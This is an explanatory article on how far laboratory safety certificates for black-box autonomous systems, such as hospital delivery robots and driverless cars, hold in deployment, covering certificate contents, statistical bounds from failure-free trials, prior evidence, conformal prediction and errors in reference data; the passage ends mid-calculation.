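# Safety assurance of black-box autonomous systems: what a laboratory certificate establishes in deployment

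## What does a laboratory safety certificate claim?

An autonomous system is a machine that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a drone that plans its own route. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and adds that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path to a goal that a remote operator chose. Engineers usually test such a machine in a controlled setting before it works among people. If it passes, they can issue a laboratory certificate, which states, based on laboratory evidence, that a named system meets a specified safety property under specified conditions.

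A laboratory certificate is narrower than legal certification, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with regulations. It is also narrower than a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and context. A laboratory certificate can be one piece of evidence in that argument. Even this evidence is scarce for some technologies. Public evidence on cars driven by a single large neural network still consists mostly of benchmark scores, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

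### The closed loop

An autonomous system works in a loop. Sensors turn part of their surroundings into signals. Perception software turns the signals into an estimate of what is where, such as "a person two metres ahead, walking left". Decision software picks an action, and motors carry it out. The action changes what the sensors pick up next. For example, when the robot slows down, the person notices and walks faster. In an "end-to-end" design, one neural network handles both perception and decision, turning camera pixels into a steering command.

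Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, write the loop as an equation. Let $s_0$ be the state of the system under test and $s_s$ the state of everything else in the scene. The system's action is

$$u_0 = \pi_0(\phi(s_0, s_s)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for perception and $\pi_0$ for the decision rule, or policy. Substituting this action into the equations of motion for the system and the other actors gives a single rule for the whole scene,

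$$s(t+1) = f(s(t);\, \omega(t)),$$

with $\omega$ for random disturbances. The tester picks a starting state and a rule for the other actors, lets the scene run, and checks whether it ever enters a set of unacceptable states, such as collisions. The tester knows neither $\pi_0$ nor the system's own equation of motion.

Safety is a property of the whole loop, because small errors can accumulate in it. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes a simulated car driving at 20 mph in a lane 3.5 m wide, with 0.668 m to spare on either side. A constant steering error pushes the car sideways by a distance that grows with the square of the time. By the paper's formula, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the margin in a little under two seconds. The average error per camera image would not reveal this, because it leaves out how long an error lasts.

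### Why even the maker faces a black box

A black-box system is one whose inputs and outputs a tester can observe, but whose internal workings are unavailable or too complex to analyse. The workings are often unavailable for commercial reasons. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Vendors protect their intellectual property by delivering such a policy as a sealed program or a remote service that takes in an observation and returns an action. In the paper's industrial example, a telecom operator buys software from several competing vendors to tilt antennas and control transmission power. The customer cannot look up what the vendor rewarded in training, and the vendor may have left out some of the customer's safety limits.

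The maker has the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusted, but no engineer wrote down a rule for when to brake. Mathematical proofs about the weights exist, but they take a lot of computation. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows, and they put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Ghalan and colleagues reached 101,888 neurons by computing bounds instead of exact answers, but they had to pose a narrow question and train small "student" networks for the purpose. They never ran the verifier on the larger "teacher" networks from which the students learned.

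Perception is the hardest part to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that every interactive system needs an accurate model of its world to act well. In an autonomous vehicle, a learned perception system builds that model, and they think nobody can assure its accuracy. Levy and Perl are more optimistic, holding that an outside tester can bound a system's failure rate with enough well-chosen samples. Either way, the maker tests the system much as an outsider does, by running it and observing what happens.

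### Kinds of laboratory

"Laboratory" covers any controlled test setting, and the settings differ in how much of the loop is real.

| Laboratory | What is real | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The system's software | Sensor signals, physics, people, traffic |
| Hardware rig (the control computer on a bench) | Software and computer, sometimes sensors and motors | The signals fed in, the loads, the surroundings |
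| Instrumented hall | The whole machine, its motion, human bodies | Layout, floor, light, who walks where |
| Closed track | The whole vehicle, the road surface, the day's weather | Traffic, and often the pedestrians |

Most trials take place in simulators, supplemented by a few on proving grounds. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the large number of trials needed and the risk that a failure in real life could be catastrophic. Simulators can also produce data that a real drive cannot. Ghalan and colleagues used the open-source driving simulator CARLA because they needed a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same camera position.

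The artificial parts of the test affect its result. In CARLA, the sun angle that the team used for "low sun" put one entire road in shadow with no street lighting, and this mild-sounding condition turned out to be the strongest disturbance on that road. The team left rain out of the study because CARLA draws it with a random element that the method could not represent. No certificate from those runs would therefore cover rain, regardless of how well the car handles it.

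Weng and colleagues also assume that the tester controls all the specified traffic participants, that every state of interest is fully observable, and that the policy stays the same throughout the test. A laboratory is set up to make these assumptions true. In a hospital corridor, nobody directs the visitors or measures where everyone stands, and the supplier may install new software overnight.

### The six parts of a certificate

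Take a delivery robot for hospitals. It runs 3,000 trials in a motion-capture hall, a room where cameras track markers on the robot and on people and so supply the reference data, the measured positions against which the testers judge each trial. In every trial people cross the robot's path. A trial fails if the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person, and the testers record no failure. A certificate built on this campaign has six parts, here with illustrative conditions:

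| Part | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| System version | One robot model with one numbered software release |
| Conditions | A flat, evenly lit hall; one to three people crossing at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s |
| Safety property | The robot never comes within 0.5 m of a person |
| Measure of success | The failure probability per trial is below a stated limit |
| Confidence | How often the statistical procedure would give a correct limit if the testers repeated the whole campaign |
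| Outside the conditions | The certificate no longer applies; the robot stops and calls staff |

The table does not include the 3,000 clean trials. They are the evidence for some failure limit above zero, at some level of confidence.

Without a version number, a certificate would appear to cover later software that nobody has tested. Weng and colleagues note that each update is usually retested on the same scenarios. They also warn that a fixed set of scenarios becomes "hackable" as systems grow more advanced.

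The conditions are the hardest entry to write. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides this domain into a taxonomy, which lists parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's speed has a range, and its smallest possible turning circle depends on its speed. The ranges are often obvious, but the dependencies can be almost impossible to write down in advance, especially when they involve weather, so many descriptions stay incomplete. Some limits come from policy rather than physics. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can handle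 a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. If it drives there during those hours, the guarantees lapse, however capable it is.

A failure probability is the chance that one run, drawn from a stated mix of conditions, violates the safety property. Defining it requires specifying how often each condition occurs, as well as which conditions are permitted. For example, the robot's domain can include both a ward where three people cross at once all day and a ward where this happens once a week, and the robot may well fail more often in the busy one.

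The safety property needs exact wording because a useless robot can satisfy a carelessly worded one. A robot that never left its charging dock would pass all 3,000 trials if nobody walked up to it. GS and colleagues rule this out by counting an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. The delivery robot's certificate has no such rule, so it doesn't establish whether any parcels were delivered.

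*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) distinguishes the measure of success from confidence, which it treats as the uncertainty in that measure. People often conflate the two. GS and colleagues also separate them in their acceptance rule. The customer first fixes the highest tolerable failure probability, for instance 0.05. The tester then computes an upper bound on the true failure probability at, say, 90% confidence, and the policy passes only if the bound is no higher than 0.05. Without the confidence level, "fails in under 5% of runs" could rest on twenty runs or on twenty thousand. The unit also matters. Levy and Perl cite the aviation requirement that a critical function such as flight control fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per working hour. To compare that with a robot's failures per trial, we would need to know how many crossings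 an hour of work contains.

Many published claims leave most of this open. The top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is that a system operating within its defined scope does what it is meant to do and creates no "unacceptable risks" at any stage of its life. That is a sensible heading for a larger argument, but as a certificate it would be untestable until someone specified a system version, a numerical threshold and a confidence level.

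### The deployment contract

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, write such a claim formally. Their subject is industrial process control, which they study on a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, and their question is whether an operator should put a trained policy to work. They define a deployment contract with four entries,

$$K = (D_{\text{contract}},\ \epsilon,\ \alpha,\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}).$$

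$D_{\text{contract}}$ is the mix of operating conditions, 70% normal and 30% stressful in the experiments. The highest acceptable failure probability is $\epsilon$, 0.05 by default. The number $\alpha$, 0.10 by default, limits how often the procedure may err. The last entry is a conventional controller that takes over when the procedure abstains from clearing the policy.

The contract lacks two of the six parts, the system version and the safety property. The policy is whatever the operator submits. Failure depends on a score that the paper defines elsewhere, equal to 1 minus a weighted sum of the violation rate (weight 0.5), a measure of the worst outcomes (0.3) and the recovery time (0.2). A run fails if the score is below 0.8, so a run with a violation rate of 40% passes with exactly 0.8 if the other two terms are zero. Those terms would be unlikely to be zero in a real plant, but someone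 who read only the contract's four entries could not know that the definition allows this. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would let more policies pass without changing the contract.

An $\alpha$ of 10% means that a policy drawn from the same pool has at most a 10% chance of being both cleared and unsafe. This guarantee is an average over many policies, so it does not give 90% confidence that a particular cleared policy is safe. If the procedure examines 100 policies and clears 20, ten of those 20 could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. The measured rate was much lower, with 4.4% of cleared policies unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method.

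These figures hold for the simulator and for the contracted mix of conditions. When Jang and colleagues shifted the conditions by 10%, the share of unsafe clearances rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% mismatch it reached 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. If the contract left out $D_{\text{contract}}$, the operator could not tell which of these numbers applied. Jang and colleagues want a deployment outside the contract to trigger the fallback or a recalibration, yet none of the four entries specifies how to detect that the plant has left it.

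### Two meanings of "not tested"

In ordinary speech, "not tested" covers cases both inside and outside the tested range. Suppose the hospital robot's trials included people crossing at 1.0 m/s and 1.2 m/s, but nobody at 1.1 m/s. A crossing at 1.1 m/s is untested but inside the range. A patient pushing a drip stand across a wet, shiny floor is outside it, because the test hall had neither drip stands nor wet floors.

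Ghalan and colleagues show why a system that passes at both ends of a range may not pass in between. They blended each clear image with its foggy, dark or low-sun counterpart at strengths from 0 to 1, and computed how far the steering could drift at every strength. A check of only the two captured images cleared a policy whose worst case lay at an intermediate strength. They call their evidence for actual failures between test cases preliminary.

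The border between inside and outside is itself uncertain because, as Christensen and colleagues note, parameters depend on one another. The hall trials may have included three people at once, and people walking at 1.5 m/s, but never three people walking at 1.5 m/s. Each value is then within its range, but the combination may be far from any that was tested.

The two cases need different arguments. If the testers drew their 3,000 trials at random from the stated mix, the result applies to that mix as a whole, including combinations that never came up, but it gives no assurance about any single combination. To cover the person at 1.1 m/s in particular, the testers need a reason why the robot cannot behave much worse at that speed than at neighbouring speeds. For the wet floor, they have no neighbouring trials to argue from, and another 30,000 trials in the same dry hall would not help. They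 would need evidence of how behaviour in the hall relates to behaviour on the ward, a limit on how far the two can differ, or a device that stops the robot when it meets a wet floor.

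## What do failure-free laboratory trials prove?

For the conditions in the hall, the delivery robot's 3,000 clean trials do support a numerical limit on how often it fails. Let $p$ be the unknown failure probability per trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

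$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 trials the limit is 0.0998%, or roughly one failed crossing in a thousand.

If the true failure probability were above the limit, fewer than one campaign in twenty would end without a failure. Concluding that there is a 95% chance the robot's failure probability is below 0.1% also requires some opinion about the robot from before the tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence mean radically different things, although people base decisions on either.

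A limit of 0.1% may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If a robot exactly at the limit met 200 people a day on a ward, it would come too close to someone about once every five days. One in twenty such robots would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure.

### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works if $k$ of the $n$ trials fail. The testers look for the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

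$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The upper limit on the failure rate is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.10%. It rises to 0.16% with one failure, 0.21% with two and 0.26% with three. A test campaign can still succeed after a single failure, provided the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) tests safety filters, software that watches a controller and takes over when it predicts trouble. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the ordinary controller hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. A filter that combined five trained networks reduced this to 4%. According to the paper's theorem, after $N$ runs with $k$ failures, the probability of a safe run follows the distribution $\text{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$.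 The 5% point of this distribution is a lower limit on that probability and equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no failures, it is $0.05^{1/N}$, the formula above in another form. For the filter's two failures in 50 runs, the bound allows a true failure probability of up to 12%.

The theorem requires testers to draw the starting states independently from the deployment distribution, the mix of conditions that the system meets in use. This is easy in a simulator, where the researchers decide what counts as deployment. Testers drew the delivery robot's starting states from the hall's mix of conditions, so the 0.1% limit applies to a ward only if the ward has the same mix.

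Tabbara and colleagues ran this final test on the assembled system because a guarantee for one component had not held for the whole system. Of their five networks, one had the widest safety margin and so intervened most readily, yet the car failed in 22% of runs with it, compared with 2% with the best network. They suspect that the early interventions put the car into situations that were rare in the network's training.

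### Trials that share a set-up

Laboratory trials are seldom fully independent. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cite shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous running as reasons. In the motion-capture hall, a hundred trials run in one morning share a camera calibration, a freshly swept floor and the same volunteers, who soon learn how the robot moves. If the robot copes with the first trial, it will probably cope with the next.

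Suppose the 3,000 trials consisted of 30 sessions of $m = 100$ trials, and that the outcomes of any two trials in the same session had a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$. The standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{3000}{1 + 99 \times 0.05} \approx 504.$$

The limit is then about 0.6%, six times as high as before. If the trials within a session always had the same outcome, the campaign would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the limit would be 9.5%.

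This correction is a rule of thumb, because it is based on the variance of an average rather than the probability of a clean record. A direct calculation gives about 0.5% if all failures come from a few bad sessions, and about 0.3% if the sessions differ more gradually. Justifying the 0.05 is harder, because three thousand passes contain no information about how failures cluster. The testers must either assume a correlation or estimate it from something that did vary, such as how close the robot came to each person.

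Shorter sessions lower the limit. At the same correlation, 300 sessions of ten trials are equivalent to about 2,070 independent trials, which gives a limit of 0.14%. Longer trials don't lower it, because a run of 1,000 control steps still counts as one trial, as Gao and colleagues point out.

### Repairs and early stopping

Real test campaigns seldom run without interruption. Suppose the robot fails in trial 1,800, the engineers change the braking software, and the next 1,200 trials have no failures. Only those 1,200 trials used the new software, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.25%.

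The engineers could run 3,000 fresh trials, which would restore the 0.1% limit if it were their only attempt. But a robot with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through each campaign of 3,000 trials without a failure. If the repairs leave that probability unchanged and the engineers run ten campaigns, the chance that at least one has no failures is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Anyone who sees only the last campaign will be far too confident, so the engineers should report the failed ones too.

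A similar problem arises when testers decide when to stop based on the results. Suppose they must show that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, and they see one failure in the first 3,000 trials. They continue to about 4,740, where one failure is acceptable, and if a second occurs, they continue to about 6,300. Each total is correct if the testers fix it in advance. But under this plan, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% gets three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%.

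Sequential tests let the tester stop early because they set stricter thresholds that account for every look at the data. Gao and colleagues describe a sequential test that compares two robot policies with up to 32% fewer trials and no loss of reliability. They contrast it with bounds designed for a fixed number of trials, which become invalid if the tester stops early.

### Failure rates too low to test

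The $3/n$ rule shows why testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required in aviation. Supporting the flight-control limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would need 340 years with no failures or software updates.

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument for safety-critical software and concluded that the necessary testing is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for $t$ hours without failure, can give only even odds that it will run for another $t$ hours without failure.

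Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, did the calculation for cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The required distance grows if fatal accidents occur during the test. In Zhao and colleagues' account of the RAND study, showing that the car is 20% better than human drivers takes about five billion miles, or more than two centuries for the same fleet.

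The same limit applies to the delivery robot if a hospital tolerates only one failure in ten million crossings. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million failure-free trials, or 57 years of non-stop testing at one minute per trial.

Simulators can produce such numbers. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator matches real driving conditions, though ten billion failure-free miles on real roads would be more than enough.

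### Adding prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues reply that testers rarely start without evidence, because the makers have already verified parts of the car, run it in simulation and added safety mechanisms. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence through a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the test results then update. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it.

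Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only two statements. The first is that, with probability $\theta$, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. The second is a floor below which the rate cannot lie, $10^{-15}$ per mile in their example, because tyres and engines occasionally fail however good the software is. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence. If there are no failures, this worst case places probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, the limit that the tester wants to prove. After $n$ clean miles,

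$$\Pr(\text{rate} \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the makers are 90% confident before road testing that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, they need 69 million failure-free miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. They need fewer miles because testing only has to reduce their doubt from 10% to 5%. If their prior confidence were 95%, they would need no road test. If it were 10%, they would need 476 million miles. The two methods give the same distance at a prior confidence of about 50%.

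The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior, and it depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence in such a car before it has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the track record of systems that engineers verified in a similar way, and failure-free runs in simulation. They put particular weight on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. That seems reasonable for a subsystem with its own sensors, but the argument is much weaker if the subsystem relies on the same learned perception as the rest of the car.

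The method is more practical for modest targets. If the delivery robot's makers could justify 90% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.01%, about 830 failure-free independent trials would support the 0.1% limit, instead of 3,000. The method cannot support a limit below the 0.01% engineering goal, however many trials are run, because the prior contains no information about lower failure probabilities.

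Conservative Bayesian inference with the 90% prior loses its advantage when failures occur. In an example with 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the makers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further road testing. It needs 19 million clean miles of its own if they are 99% sure, and 170 million if they are 80% sure. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the makers had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but have only a comparison for the new one. A repair therefore needs its own verification evidence, not just a judgment that the system is probably no worse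 than before.

### Bounding the next error

A pass-or-fail record leaves out how large the errors were. Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose that in each of 99 trials the testers measure the distance between the robot's estimate of a person's position and the position the hall's cameras recorded. They take the 95th smallest error, say 12 cm. The next error will be at most that large with a probability of at least 95%.

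The proof needs no assumption about how the perception software works or what shape the distribution of errors has. Together with the next error there are 100 values, and if no position in the order is special, the next one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore falls among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100. For $K$ past errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule: take the error with rank

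$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ past errors to give a finite limit, which is 19 for a 95% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%.

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution, including the next error, stays the same if they are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. Errors that grow as a lens gets dirty violate it, because later errors tend to be larger. Distribution shift also violates it, as when 99 errors come from the hall and the next comes from a ward with different light. The method also requires the true positions, so inaccuracies in the reference data affect the limit.

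The 95% is an average over repetitions of the whole exercise, each with 99 new past errors and one new test. Lindemann and colleagues checked this in a simulated navigation task with noisy sensors, repeating the exercise 500 times for each of three sample sizes. The limit held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases. But for any single set of 99 errors, the true rate can be higher or lower. It follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution if the errors vary continuously, so about one set in twenty produces a limit that holds less than 91% of the time.

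The distinction also matters for the delivery robot. By the averaging argument, after 3,000 clean trials the next one fails with a probability of at most 1/3,001, or about 0.03%. This is a third of the 0.1% limit because it averages over lucky and unlucky campaigns, while the 0.1% limit allows for the possibility that this campaign was a lucky one. A hospital that buys robots based on a single campaign should use 0.1%.

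Tabbara and colleagues derive their Beta distribution from conformal prediction, but in their proof they choose $\delta$ after counting the failures, whereas the standard result assumes $\delta$ is fixed beforehand. It is therefore safest to take only the 5% point from their theorem, because the binomial calculation supports it independently.

### Trial counts in robot research

Published robot experiments are usually far smaller than any of these campaigns. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

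Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, though these were training runs rather than physical trials. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with ten physical runs per method and task, a success rate of 30% has an interval of 11% to 60%. The paper cautions against treating differences between such results as significant.

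Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure probability as high as 13.9%, by the zero-failure formula. A robot that fails one time in eight would pass all 20 trials 7% of the time. Gao and colleagues also give the corresponding two-sided interval for the success rate, which has a lower end of 83.2%. After 50 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is still 5.8%.

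Most of these papers aim to show that one method beats another rather than to certify a robot, but comparisons also need many trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Abuelsamen recommends about 100 real trials to measure a single rate to within ten percentage points. His full protocol for comparing two policies on three tasks requires 942 trials, and nobody has run it yet. At one minute per trial, it would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring.

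Automation could make larger numbers of trials practical. Both surveys report that AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores a robot arm without a human operator, completed about 850 drawer-opening and similar trials in a day with three human interventions. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take three and a half days. However, no people walk through an AutoEval cell. Its developers also accepted automatic scoring once it was more than 95% accurate, which is not nearly accurate enough to count failures that occur once in a thousand trials.

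## How accurate must the reference data be?

The 0.1% limit on the delivery robot's failure rate assumes that the testers scored all 3,000 trials correctly. If the hall's cameras lost track of somebody for half a second, the robot may have come within 0.5 m of them without anyone noticing.

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish ground truth, which describes the world perfectly and objectively, from a reference, which approximates it with measured data. Outside a simulator nobody has the ground truth, so testers judge a system against a reference. The paper requires only that the reference measuring system be better than the one under test, and that is enough for finding faults during development. For a certificate, testers also need to know how large the reference errors are and when they occur,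 because the certified number depends on both.

### Where reference data come from

| Source | Strength | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Locates a marker to within millimetres | Hidden or swapped markers; limbs, bags and people without markers |
| Extra sensors on the tested vehicle | Need no outside equipment | Objects hidden from the vehicle's position |
| Satellite positioning on other road users | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Weak signal near buildings, trees and tunnels; covers only people and vehicles with a receiver |
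| Drones and roadside cameras | Cover objects hidden from the vehicle | Treetops and bridges in the way; mismatched clocks and positions |
| Human labels on recordings | Cover anything a person can recognise | Missed small or half-hidden objects; badly placed outlines |
| Simulator state | Exact for the simulated scene | The scene itself may be unrealistic |

A reference source can measure the wrong quantity very accurately. A marker on a person's chest gives the position of the chest, but the certificate concerns the nearest part of the body, and an outstretched arm may be half a metre closer to the robot. Measuring equipment can also change the test. Hoss and colleagues point out that carrying a satellite receiver in a backpack alters how a pedestrian appears to the vehicle's sensors.

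Extra sensors on the vehicle suit driver-assistance systems better than driverless cars, which often already carry the best available sensors. The most common solution is therefore to have people label the recordings from the tested sensors, usually with help from software that can use both earlier and later parts of a recording. Such labels allow a fair test of the perception software, but they provide no independent check of the sensors or of where the maker mounted them.

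Timing matters whenever the reference runs on its own clock. If the robot drives at 1 m/s and a person walks straight towards it at 1.5 m/s, the gap between them closes by 5 cm in 20 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 cm in that time.

### Judging trials, measuring errors, setting monitors

Besides judging trials, testers use reference data to measure perception error, the difference between what the system perceives and the ground truth. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the perceived world as $\tilde{W} = W + E$, where $W$ is the true state of the surroundings and $E$ the error. A tester has only a reference $R = W + \varepsilon$ with an error $\varepsilon$ of its own, and so measures

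$$\tilde{W} - R = E - \varepsilon.$$

If the robot's and the reference's position errors along one axis are unrelated, their variances add. A robot whose estimates scatter by 5 cm, measured against a reference that also scatters by 5 cm, appears to scatter by 7.1 cm and looks worse than it is. Shared errors cancel instead. If a bent camera mount shifts every person's measured position 10 cm to the left, and the testers take their reference positions from the same camera, they measure an error of zero.

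The subtraction also requires both lists to contain the object. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of error: missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes, and wrong positions, sizes or orientations. If both the robot and the reference miss a person, no error of any kind is recorded. According to the paper, one long gap in tracking may matter more than the average error over the same period. A reference made of scattered still images would therefore not be enough. The paper's experiments used a simulator, which offers "perfect ground truth" only about the simulated street.

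Engineers also need reference data to calibrate runtime monitors, the components that check during operation whether the system is still within its certified limits. Suppose a monitor warns when the system overlooks a person. On a set of labelled recordings it raises 100 alarms, 40 of them for real people whom the labels omit. The engineers count those 40 as false alarms and make the monitor less sensitive. In deployment, the monitor will then miss more of the people it was meant to detect, and there will be no reference data to reveal the mistake.

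### Missed failures and false alarms

Let $m$ be the share of real failures that the reference misses, and $f$ the share of safe trials that it wrongly flags as failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, the testers record failures at the rate

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

A clean record of 3,000 trials limits $q$, not $p$, to 0.0998%. Since $f$ cannot be negative, the limit on the true rate is

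$$p \le \frac{0.0998\%}{1-m}.$$

If the reference misses 20% of real failures, the robot's limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The limit rises to 0.2% if the reference misses 50% of them, and to 1% if it misses 90%. If the testers know the miss rate $m$, they can compensate by running more trials. When $m$ is 20%, about 3,750 clean trials bring the limit back to 0.1%.

False alarms, by contrast, can make a robot fail certification even when it meets the certified limit. Suppose the robot's true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, and the reference flags 1% of safe trials as failures. In 3,000 trials, the testers can expect 1.5 real failures and 30 false ones. If they counted all 31 or so as real, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4%, well above the 0.1% limit.

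Solving the equation for $p$ gives the usual correction,

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f},$$

but it is of little use here. The number of false alarms varies by five or six from one campaign to the next, which swamps the 1.5 real failures. The testers would also have to know $f$ extremely well, because a false-alarm rate of 0.95% instead of 1% changes the expected count by 1.5, as much as all the real failures together.

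It is easier to review the recordings of the 31 flagged trials one by one. The testers then know which alarms were false, and $f$ no longer matters. To find missed failures the same way, they would have to review nearly 3,000 passes, because nothing marks which of them are wrong.

### Clearances near the limit

Suppose the smallest distance recorded in a trial is 0.54 m, and the reference can be wrong by up to 0.05 m. The true distance lies between 0.49 m and 0.59 m, so the recording does not establish that the robot kept the required 0.50 m. To establish that, the testers need a measured clearance of at least 0.55 m.

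This allowance makes the test harder to pass. If a robot actually keeps 0.52 m away from people, its measured distance could be anywhere from 0.47 m to 0.57 m, so it would often fail the stricter rule. Its makers would need a more accurate instrument or a robot that keeps a greater distance.

The allowance must also cover the largest error rather than the average one. If the reference stays within 0.05 m in only 99% of trials, 30 of the 3,000 may have larger errors. Large reference errors and real failures often have the same cause, so these errors may be more common in failed trials than in safe ones. If they were not, at most 1% of failures would go undetected, and the limit would rise by only a hundredth of its value.

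### Shared blind spots

Suppose the testers have no motion capture and label people in the recordings from the robot's own camera. Low sun through a window washes out part of the image, so the robot does not detect a person walking there and does not brake. The labeller sees the same washed-out image and marks nobody, so the trial is recorded as having no failure. For failures of this kind, $m$ is close to 1, and dividing by $1-m$ gives no useful limit.

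An average value of $m$ can hide a kind of failure that the reference never catches. If the reference catches 80% of ordinary failures and none of those caused by glare, the clean record limits ordinary failures to 0.125%. It does not limit failures caused by glare, so the robot might fail in every crossing with glare.

Using a separately trained neural network as the reference may not avoid this problem, because its errors can coincide with those of the system under test. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether such networks make independent errors on simple classification tasks, with images such as handwritten characters and small photographs. Even networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights had errors with a correlation of about 0.60.

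That figure translates directly into missed failures. If the robot's network and the reference network each err with probability $e$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{reference errs} \mid \text{robot errs}) = e + \rho(1-e).$$

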